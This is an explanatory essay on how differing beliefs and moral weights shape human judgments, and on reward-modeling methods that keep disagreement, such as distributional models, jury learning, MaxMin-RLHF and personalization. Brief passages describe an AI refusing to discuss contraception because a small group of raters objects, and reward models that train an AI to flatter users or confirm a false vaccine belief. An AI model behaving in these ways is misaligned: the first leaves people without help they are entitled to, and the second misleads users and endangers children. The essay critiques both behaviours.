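Few experiments have corrected a belief people actually held about harm and then measured whether their moral judgment changed. The closest ones told participants how harmful an act was in a story. Pratt and colleagues had people read about Jordan going to a festival while ill, and varied whether the illness was contagious. People who read that it was contagious saw going to the festival as much more of a moral issue. The researchers then estimated how much of this effect came through perceived harm and how much through disgust. Perceived harm accounted for about 86 percent of the two combined.

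That figure is less certain than the effect itself. Participants rated harm, disgust and morality after reading the same story, so some may have rated Jordan's behavior as harmful because they already thought it was wrong. They also rated how much they saw the behavior as a moral issue, not how wrong they thought it was. And because Jordan is fictional, nobody had an existing belief to give up. The experiment shows that information about harm changes people's moral judgments when they accept it, and getting them to accept it is easier in a story than in a dispute over vaccines.

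In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) report an experiment that changed participants' beliefs about the abilities of an AI they could watch. They suggest that raters judge an AI's behavior partly by what they think it is capable of. For example, a self-driving car that drives perfectly can save time by taking a short road along a cliff, but a less capable car should take the longer road. Two raters who care equally about safety could therefore prefer different roads if they disagree about how well the car drives.

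Some participants first watched a video of a simulated car driving well, others watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a control group watched neither. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing one faster drive and one more cautious drive, both legal. Those who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious drives more than those who had seen the good driving. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would give the more cautious answers about 66 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The effect was small, and neither group differed reliably from the control group.

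The analysis also left out a lot of data. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers removed eight of those at random to make the groups equal. They then used only the answers that people said they were extremely confident in. The result still supports the idea that beliefs affect preferences, because the researchers assigned the videos at random. But a crash video can also make people think more about safety, which would change how much weight they give safety as well as their beliefs about the car.

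Evidence can change what people do as well as what they believe. In one experiment, participants saw evidence for true claims about health and against false ones. As their beliefs changed, so did their choice of health campaigns to donate to. The same happened in a follow-up experiment on politically charged topics. The two experiments had 576 participants in total. Choosing a campaign is closer to a moral decision than rating a claim as true, but people can change their view of where money does the most good without changing their view of what is wrong.

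Corrections can also wear off. In a British survey experiment with 1,841 people, a fact check of the claim that immigration from the European Union hurts the National Health Service corrected people's beliefs, but the effect had disappeared by the follow-up survey. Researchers who re-ask people only once, immediately after correcting them, may overestimate how much lasting agreement information can produce.

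A better experiment would give a random half of the participants true information about a disputed harm, then measure everyone's beliefs and verdicts immediately and again some weeks later. Suppose the information raised perceived vulnerability by an average of 0.3 and condemnation by 0.15. The weight on perceived vulnerability would then be about 0.5 (0.15/0.3) for the people whose beliefs changed, if the information affected their verdicts only through those beliefs.

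### When the verdict changes the belief

People who already think an act is wrong tend to see more harm in it, so a difference in values can produce a difference in beliefs. The formula doesn't account for this, because it treats perceived vulnerability as something people work out before they judge.

Suppose both raters have the same evidence about lobsters, which by itself would lead each of them to a vulnerability of 0.4. Suppose also that each rater's condemnation raises the vulnerability they perceive:

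perceived vulnerability = 0.4 + 0.5 × condemnation

If the first rater has a weight of 1 and the second has a weight of 0.4, the first rater's perceived vulnerability and condemnation both settle at 0.8, while the second's settle at 0.5 and 0.2. These are the same ratings as before, and the raters would disagree about the facts if we asked them about lobsters. A researcher who held perceived vulnerability at 0.8 for both would predict that the second rater's condemnation would rise to 0.32, and would therefore attribute a fifth of the gap to different beliefs. But the whole disagreement came from the raters' weights, because both started with the same evidence.

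Research on capital punishment suggests that moral arguments can change factual beliefs even when no calculation is involved. People who read essays about whether the death penalty is inherently right or wrong changed their beliefs about its drawbacks and benefits, although the essays contained no information about either.

Randomly assigning information avoids part of this problem, because the change in belief then comes from the information the researchers provide, not from the participants' verdicts. But values can also affect whether people accept the information. *Correcting COVID-19 Misconceptions Requires Caution* (Trevors and Duffy, 2020) found that people with the strongest moral concerns about group cohesion or individual freedom were more likely to reject corrections of false beliefs about the disease. People with different values may therefore learn different amounts from the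 same evidence.

### Whether better information would bring agreement

If people share the same weights and differ only in their beliefs, enough good information would bring their judgments together. Womick and colleagues hope that liberals and conservatives will understand each other better once they recognize that both sides care about harm. But information can settle only the questions that evidence can answer, and only if both sides trust it.

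If people have different weights, information can increase disagreement. Suppose the two raters' weights are 1 and 0.25, and both at first think that a lobster's vulnerability is only 0.2. Their ratings are 0.2 and 0.05, so they seem almost to agree. When both learn that the vulnerability is 0.8, their ratings become 0.8 and 0.2, and the gap is four times as large. The raters always cared to different degrees, but this made little difference to their ratings while they both believed that lobsters hardly suffer.

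Existing data do not show how much disagreement would disappear if people were better informed. In the study of six disputed political acts, controlling for how vulnerable people thought the victims were reduced the link between politics and moral judgment by about a third. That figure would be too low if the study measured people's beliefs imprecisely, and too high if people's moral judgments influenced their beliefs about vulnerability. The study also covered only beliefs about victims, not beliefs about what an act causes or what the person doing it intended.

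In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, the best-known proposal for basing an AI's goals on the wishes of better-informed people. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act mainly where those wishes agreed.

If people differ only in their beliefs, knowing more would resolve most of their disagreement, and the AI could find much that they agree on. If their weights differ, agreement would have to come from the other conditions, such as growing up together. Those conditions could change people's values instead of correcting their mistakes, and people with different values may disagree about which changes are improvements. The proposal also requires the AI to separate beliefs from values. To predict what the second rater would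 say with better information, it has to know whether the original 0.2 came from a low vulnerability or a low weight. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that it cannot learn this from behavior without normative assumptions, so the people who choose those assumptions would influence what the AI concludes everyone's informed wishes are.

Even an AI that perfectly separated perceptions from values would have to decide what to do when a person values something because of a false belief. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* gives the example of a person who values smoking only because they falsely believe it has almost no effect on health. The AI could help the person smoke, as they want, or refuse, because they would not want to if they knew the risks. It could also explain the risks and let the person decide. That is harder when an AI acts for millions of people at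 once, since many will never hear the explanation and some will not believe it.

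## Methods that keep the disagreement

A reward model can give a joke about the Bible the same score whether everyone finds it mildly amusing or half its readers love it and half hate it. Researchers have built models that can tell these cases apart. Some predict the whole range of people's judgments, and others predict what each person or group would say. Neither kind settles what an AI should do when one action affects people who disagree about it.

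### Predicting a range of judgments

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that pooled comparisons rank answers by their Borda count, also proposed a remedy called distributional preference learning. It uses the same pooled comparisons, with no record of who made them. But the model gives each answer a distribution, which shows how likely each possible score is, instead of one score. In the simplest version this is a bell curve with a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the model predicts choices with the formula:

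P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula gives A a 92 percent chance of winning. If people disagree much more about A, so that its standard deviation is 3 but its mean is still 1, its chance falls to 63 percent. The model can learn this spread without knowing who the raters are, because a divisive answer loses some comparisons with poor answers and wins some against excellent ones.

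Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between answers rather than from disagreement about the same answer. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The model had therefore detected the mixture of standards, although the data did not label them.

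A distribution also makes cautious choices possible. The researchers ranked each answer by the score that only 1 percent of its distribution falls below. On the jailbreak test, a standard reward model ranked the harmful answer higher 25 percent of the time. A cautious model that used a fixed set of possible scores instead of a bell curve did so 13 percent of the time, and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness (66 percent accuracy, compared with 68). Without the cautious rule, the same model ranked the harmful answer higher 32 percent of the time, so the improvement came from the rule.

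Caution makes sense for jailbreaks because a harmful answer is usually worse than an unnecessary refusal. It works poorly as a rule for moral disputes because it lets a small group block anything it hates. An AI that followed this rule might refuse to discuss contraception because a few percent of raters strongly condemned it.

Comparisons also don't show how large a disagreement is. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. A standard deviation of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, although the rescaling doesn't change the order of the answers, even under the cautious rule.

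Their solution is to add two rough labels to each answer, one for whether it is at least acceptable and one for whether it is good. Suppose "acceptable" starts at a score of 0 and "good" at 1. If 84 percent of people find an answer at least acceptable and 16 percent find it good, its mean and standard deviation are both about 0.5. If the figures are 69 and 31 percent, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 1, so people disagree twice as much.

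Adding such labels improved reward models on four datasets with frequent disagreement. But the researchers took the labels from other reward models and AI judges instead of asking many people about each answer, so the fitted spread may partly reflect something other than human disagreement.

A bell curve has only one peak, so when people either love or hate a joke, it wrongly puts most of them in the middle. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with diffusion, a technique also used in image generators. The model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a score remains. Repeating this produces many scores, which can cluster in more than one place. In a comparison with repeated human ratings, the predicted distributions had more peaks where people disagreed more.

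However, Wang and colleagues usually rank answers by averaging these scores into one number, which discards the peaks just before the decision. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns more generally that a method that accounts for diversity stops being plural if it ends by reducing several acceptable answers to one target.

An AI could instead vary its answers. If 60 percent of people find an act acceptable, the AI would call it acceptable 60 percent of the time. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers have tried to train models to do this. It also discusses an earlier method that combines models of different communities, such as Democrats and Republicans, in proportion to their share of the population. That method works only if each model represents its community well, which is hard to test.

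A simpler approach, which needs no training, is to prompt models with values that people often cite. Russo and colleagues drew these values at random, weighted by how often people mention them on each topic, and improved the match with human verdicts by 64 percent. This is useful for simulating public opinion, but someone who asks for advice once gets a verdict that depends on which values happened to be drawn, with no sign that other people would disagree. Telling that person how opinion divides would be more informative.

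### Modeling individual raters

A prediction that 40 percent of people will object to a comment doesn't show who they are. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) train a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new comment. The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women divided equally among four racial groups. The system repeatedly draws raters who match this makeup, predicts their ratings, and combines the predictions into a verdict.

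Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for detecting toxic comments. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as a large standard dataset implies. Using these juries changed 14 percent of the verdicts. A model that predicts each juror's rating was off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everyone.

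Gordon and colleagues argue that no classifier can please every user, so someone has to choose whose judgments count. A jury makes that choice visible but doesn't make it fair, since a moderator could fill it with people who share his views. The jurors' votes are also only predictions, and Homayounirad and colleagues found that predicting each person's labels was a poor way to find out where people would disagree.

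Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, modeled individual raters' moral judgments using 35,108 tweets that 23 trained raters had labeled by the five moral foundations. A standard model that saw only the text scored 62.6 out of 100 on F1 when predicting individual labels. Adding each rater's tendency to use each label, which took only 69 extra numbers per foundation, raised the score to 66.8. Letting the model learn how each rater responds to different features of the text raised it to 72.8. The improvement was largest for purity, where the score rose from 56.3 to 72.9. Raters had agreed less about purity than about care or fairness.

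These results are good evidence that moral disagreement is partly predictable, but weaker evidence that raters perceive morality differently. Ren and colleagues found that counting how often each rater used each label worked about as well as the model with 69 extra numbers. Some of what that model learned may therefore be labeling habits, such as a reluctance to call any tweet moral.

The most detailed model was also worse than the standard one at predicting the raters' combined label. Some raters had never labeled the same tweets as others, so the combined prediction relied on guesses about how people would judge tweets they hadn't labeled. The method also requires the rater's identity, so it can't be used directly for a new person.

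Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, developed a method that can. It summarizes each person's preferences in a short list of numbers, z, and adds this to the usual formula:

P(person *i* prefers A to B) = σ(r(A, zᵢ) − r(B, zᵢ))

One part of the model estimates z from a few of the person's choices, and another uses z to score new answers. The value function therefore includes the perceiver, as Aliman and Kester wanted, but the model learns it from behavior.

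In one test, one simulated user preferred helpful answers and another preferred honest ones. The method predicted their choices with 76 percent accuracy, compared with 47 percent for a standard reward model. With four simulated users and a smaller language model, the figures were 61 and 53 percent. The researchers had removed cases on which all the users agreed, so the standard model could hardly do better than guessing. The method still did better when a quarter of the answers used to estimate z were wrong, but it lost its advantage when half were.

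Real people are harder to predict. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that reward models trained on people's ratings of personalized answers had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. Even trained raters agreed only moderately about which answers suited a user. Larger models aren't always better at this. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models judge individual users' preferences, a 20-billion-parameter model scored 63 to 67 percent across three topics, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 66 to 75 percent.

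### Protecting the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, point out that even an accurate reward model for every group does not settle what a single AI should do for all of them. They propose training the AI to maximize the score of whichever group does worst:

maximize the minimum, over groups *g*, of the average score that *g* gives the AI's answers

The method first sorts raters into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. People of the same background often disagree about harm, so sorting raters by their answers has an advantage over sorting them by age or ethnicity. Once the groups are set, each step of training improves the AI's answers for the group with the lowest score.

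Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different preferences. A single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70 percent accuracy when the groups were the same size. Accuracy fell to 49 percent when the first group was twice as large, and to 42 percent when it was ten times as large. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained AI's answers over the original model's.

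| Training method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward model, first group twice as large | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward model, first group ten times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% |

MaxMin served the second group much better than the single reward models trained on unequal groups did, with little or no loss to the first group. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe MaxMin's raters as evenly divided, so the fairest comparison is with the single reward model trained on equal groups. Compared with that model, MaxMin gave the second group a gain of eight points, though part of that gain could be due to chance because the test used only 50 prompts. Two other pairs of simulated groups showed the same pattern with smaller gains.

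MaxMin works less well for small minorities, who may need it most. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated an earlier experiment with film reviews, in which the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. MaxMin served the minority poorly when the minority made up less than about 20 percent of raters. It learns each group's values only from that group's choices, so a small group gets an inaccurate reward model. SharedRep-RLHF instead learns features that matter to everyone from all the data, and uses each group's choices only to estimate how much weight that group gives them. This raised win rates by up to 20 percent.

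MaxMin also needs a common scale to compare scores across groups, which more data would not provide. Suppose the first group scores answer A at 3 and answer B at 1, while the second scores A at 0 and B at 2. The lowest score is 0 for A and 1 for B, so MaxMin chooses B. If 2 is subtracted from both of the first group's scores, the model still predicts the same choices for that group, but the lowest scores become 0 for A and −1 for B, so MaxMin chooses A. Developers can avoid this by measuring each group's gain over the starting model, but that assumes the starting model treats the groups equally well.

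### Looking for a settlement

Protecting the worst-served group can also greatly reduce the benefits to everyone else. If one proposal gives three groups benefits of 10, 100 and 100, and another gives each group 11, the MaxMin rule selects the second. Multiplying the benefits selects the first, because its product is 100,000 and the second's is 1,331. Participants in a study by Moore and colleagues preferred compromises with a larger product to ones with a larger sum. They also preferred the product to the MaxMin rule.

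The strength of the preference depended on how the researchers presented the options. When the product and the sum favored different proposals, participants who saw only numbers gave answers that matched the product 54 percent of the time and the sum 17 percent of the time. With charts, between 67 and 76 percent of answers matched the product. People who saw only numbers seem to have found the task difficult, since they chose the best proposal only 42 percent of the time even when both rules agreed on it. Participants were also judging benefits to imaginary groups, so the experiment measured what outsiders consider a good compromise and did not test whether the losing side would accept it.

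Another advantage of multiplication over Aliman and Kester's weighted sum is that the units don't matter. Doubling all of one group's numbers doubles every proposal's product, so the ranking stays the same. But benefits must still be measured from a starting point, usually what each group would get without an agreement, and the groups may disagree about that.

People can also discuss a compromise instead of having a formula choose it. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues tested an AI mediator with small groups in Britain. Participants wrote their opinions on a political question. The AI drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, then revised a draft after participants criticized it. Participants tended to prefer the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterward. However, endorsing a statement is easier than living under a law, and people with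 different views can both accept a statement if it is vague.

Some people may accept a procedure even when they dislike its result. In a survey of about 1,000 American online workers, about 20 percent strongly agreed that early abortion was immoral, and about 45 percent strongly disagreed. Most of those who did not think it immoral said that strong evidence that the fetus was conscious would not change their minds. This suggests that the dispute is not only about whether the fetus can suffer.

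The survey then asked about seven methods of deciding policy, including democracy, a debate between well-intentioned experts, and thinking about the issue for a long time. Participants imagined a future society in which everyone was well educated, well-intentioned and smarter than the smartest people today. They also imagined that each method reached the opposite of their own view on abortion. On average, they still leaned toward agreeing that six of the seven would produce good policy. The exception was choosing a policy that their friends and family agreed with.

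This gives some support to basing an AI's decisions on a process of reflection rather than people's current opinions. But people in surveys tend to agree with the statements they read, and most participants expected the procedures to move society closer to their own views. The sample was not nationally representative, and none of the questions mentioned AI. It is also easier to accept defeat in an imaginary society than in one's own.

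AI companies have tried consulting the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The two organizations trained an experimental model on rules that had broad support and left out ones that divided the participants. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge possible answers to sensitive questions. It compared their judgments with its own rules and revised some of the rules. Such consultations can show a company where its rules differ from public opinion, but the company still has to decide what to do where the public is divided.

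### Personal and shared decisions

Many disagreements don't need to be settled, because each person can have what they want. Poddar and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts away dishes the way one household prefers, even if the neighbors arrange theirs differently. A chatbot can give short answers to one user and long ones to another. But a government's vaccine requirement cannot suit both a parent who opposes it and one who supports it.

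Whether a decision can be left to each person depends on who it affects, not on how strongly people feel about it. A chatbot can tell an irreverent joke in private to someone who enjoys it, but a filter that deletes the joke from a forum removes it for every member. Sometimes a different design can make a shared decision personal. For example, the forum could hide such jokes only from members who don't want to see them. This would not satisfy a believer who thinks the joke mistreats God no matter who reads it.

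Suppose the forum needs one rule for everyone, and its AI has exact data on how much members value each option. The table gives their scores, assuming a point is worth the same to every member. The product column multiplies the groups' scores, weighting each by the group's size.

| Rule for jokes about religion | 60% of members | 40% of members | Average | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
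| Leave them up | 6 | 1 | 4.0 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Put them behind a warning | 5 | 4 | 4.6 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Delete them | 2 | 10 | 5.2 | 2 | 3.8 |

A majority vote would leave the jokes up, and choosing the highest average would delete them. Protecting the worst-served group would put them behind a warning, as would choosing the highest product. Better predictions of the members' judgments can't resolve this, because the table already contains those judgments. Someone has to decide which rule is fair. Members could vote on that, but they might disagree about whether a majority should decide.

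Personalization avoids this problem for private choices, but critics can object that it may entrench mistaken perceptions. A mother who believes the measles vaccine causes autism may prefer answers that agree with her. A model fitted to her choices would score those answers highly, and the AI would keep confirming a belief that a less accommodating source might have corrected. Her mistake could also harm her child and other children, so the choice of answer is not entirely private.

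One reply is that developers can personalize an AI's tone and priorities without personalizing its factual claims. The AI could take the mother's concern for her child seriously and still tell her that large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. This works well where the evidence is clear. It is harder to apply to the question of whether lobsters suffer, because the facts are uncertain and developers can't tell from a user's choices whether they reflect a belief or a value.

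A single model may spread the majority's mistakes to everyone, as defenders of personalization can also point out. But critics can find a shared mistake more easily because they see the same answers as everyone else, while nobody but the mother may ever see what a personalized AI tells her.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) proposes changing what developers reward. It argues that a reward model that scores an answer higher just because it agrees with the user trains the AI to give in. The AI should revise its position only in response to new evidence or a new argument, and developers should test this by having users push back without offering either. An AI trained this way could adapt to the mother's values without adopting her mistake. But she might rate it lower for disagreeing with her, so developers could not rely on her ratings alone to train it.
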